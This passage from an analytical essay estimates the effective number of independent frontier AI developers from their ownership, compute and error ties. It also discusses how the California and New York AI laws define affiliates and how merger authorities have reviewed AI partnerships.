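The most obvious objection is that the ties are guesses. Nobody has measured a tie of 0.5 between two developers, and a figure as precise as 2.7 could make the guess look more reliable than it is. This is a good reason to publish a range. In the example with two pairs, a tie between 0.3 and 0.7 gives an effective number between 2.4 and 3.1. Even with a guess this rough, the four developers count as more than two independent developers but fewer than four.

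Some ties are easier to estimate than others. Google's share of Anthropic's profit is public, and spending gives a rough idea of how much capacity Anthropic rents from each supplier. Researchers can measure shared errors. The chance that two developers would give in to the same order is much more speculative, because cases are rare and companies may obey in private.

Another objection is that the answer is soon out of date. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers. By 27 October, Google was third, and a more recent version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* has Gemini 4 Carbon alongside Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could also end by mid-2027, which would remove the largest tie in the compute row. A count therefore needs a date and a list of the contracts whose ending would change it.

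The most serious objection to an effective number of developers is that a single number hides too much. It can fall because there are fewer developers, because one has become much larger than the others, or because they have become more alike, and these problems call for different remedies. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness similarity and richness* (Chen and Grinfeld, 2024) treats the three as separate aspects of diversity. Anyone publishing an effective number of developers should also give the plain count of developers, their shares and the ties between them.

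The number's purpose should also be clear. Leinster and Cobbold let the user choose what similarity means. Choosing genetic similarity, for example, produces a measure of genetic diversity. The ranges below apply the same approach to the nine developers, treating them as equal in size. The values for the ties are rough guesses informed by the cases, and readers who disagree can put other values into the formula.

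| Purpose | What a tie means | Ties assumed | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | The fraction of a rival's profit that a developer receives | 0.13 from Google to Anthropic, 0.1 to 0.36 from Alibaba to Moonshot, 0 to 0.1 from Google to SpaceX | 8.4 to 8.8 |
| Refusing an order within weeks | The chance that both give in together | 0.7 to 1 within each country | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Refusing an order over a year | The same | 0.1 to 0.4 among American developers, 0.5 to 0.9 among Chinese ones | 2.9 to 4.8 |
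| Second opinions | The correlation between errors | 0.3 to 0.6 for every pair | 1.6 to 2.6 |

The same nine developers count as nearly nine independent developers for competition, but only about two for an urgent refusal or a second opinion. Averaging these ranges would not be useful. The competition figure also assumes equal shares and would be much lower with real revenues, as the Chinese firms' revenue illustrates.

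The table omits survival because an industry-wide figure would mislead the people who need it. Most of the nine developers have no known compute ties to one another, so their effective number would be high. But a hospital that uses Claude with Grok as a backup has only two suppliers, and one rents perhaps 39% to 52% of its capacity from the other. For that hospital, the two count as about 1.6 or 1.7 suppliers. With Claude and Kimi instead, the number would probably be close to 2.

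### How state AI laws draw the line

Legislators have to choose a rule that companies can apply before they train a model, which leaves little room for effective numbers. California and New York both chose control as the test. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* use identical words to define an affiliate as a person, including a company, "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries.

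The definition helps determine which developers have the heaviest duties. Under either law, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Including affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

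Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains such a model. If Google controls it, Google's revenue counts and the start-up is large. If Google owns 40% without controlling it, only the start-up's $20 million counts, even if Google supplies all its chips. Neither law's definitions explain what control means, so a dispute over a 40% stake could be hard to settle. Control doesn't affect whether Google and Anthropic count as large, because each has far more than $500 million in revenue.

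These laws also produce a different list of developers from the one-year rule. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the legal threshold, although the model outscored o3. It also puts GPT-5 below the threshold, but calls that estimate speculative. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, but it does not have to review the definition of "affiliate".

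New York also has a disclosure rule that covers ownership stakes well below control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must file an ownership statement with the state. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more.

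OpenAI, which is still private, would therefore have to name Microsoft, and also Amazon if it owns at least 5% of OpenAI. Anthropic went public in November, so it would not have to name Amazon or Google, although each owns more than 10% of it. This omission does little harm because Anthropic's prospectus disclosed both stakes. But a state official who relied only on these statements would see more ties at OpenAI than at Anthropic just because Anthropic had listed its shares.

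### The record of merger reviews

Merger authorities have examined many of the same ties, and few of the deals have received a full review. The decisions that Vaithyanathan surveys, together with two others on Google's and Microsoft's partnerships and Brazil's clearance of the Inflection deal, which Baumert reported, come to this:

| Authority | Outside merger law | Treated as a merger |
|---|---|---|
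| UK | Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, Amazon and Anthropic, Google and Anthropic | Microsoft and Inflection, cleared |
| Germany | Microsoft and OpenAI | None |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | None (it took no decision on Inflection after seven countries withdrew their requests) |
| Brazil | Nvidia and the software company Run:ai, Microsoft and Mistral, Google and Character.AI | Microsoft and Inflection, ordered to notify and then cleared |

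Vaithyanathan argues that companies design deals to stay on the left side of this table. A minority stake combined with an exclusive licence and a compute contract can give a buyer much of what it wants from an acquisition, including influence over the board and an early look at the next funding round. The companies don't have to notify an authority or risk it forcing them to sell. Advisory firms increasingly recommend using deal structure to manage that risk. Vaithyanathan doubts that a test with a known boundary can restrain companies that plan around it.

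Some details fit this argument. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, just under the 15% below which the UK authority has rarely found material influence. Microsoft loosened its hold on OpenAI's compute six weeks before the UK decision. But Google can waive the cap and has no votes, and Anthropic's founders had their own reasons to keep votes away from suppliers. When a deal gives an investor little control, the developer may have insisted on those terms.

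The table is also weaker evidence about control than it looks, because some deals avoided review for other reasons. The UK authority could not review Amazon's deal because Anthropic sold too little in the UK, and Germany gave a similar reason for not reviewing the OpenAI deal. The UK authority believed that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but had gained it too long ago for the authority to investigate. Lower revenue thresholds and longer deadlines would have brought some of these deals under review without changing the test of control.

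A broader test would also catch ordinary investment, so Vaithyanathan expects regulators would need new kinds of evidence to distinguish it from real influence. If every shared holding required a review, officials would have to examine all 95 investors with shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, most of which probably have no influence over either company. Reviewing only investors that own at least 5% of both would leave very few, but it would miss Nvidia, which sells chips to both developers and owned less than 5% of each in March 2026.

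Some proposals would break the ties rather than measure them. One would bar cloud companies from competing in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Of the nine listed developers, this would affect Google, Alibaba and perhaps SpaceX, because it now rents out so much computing capacity. If all three sold their model businesses to new owners, nine developers would remain, with fewer ties between them. If they closed those businesses, six would remain.
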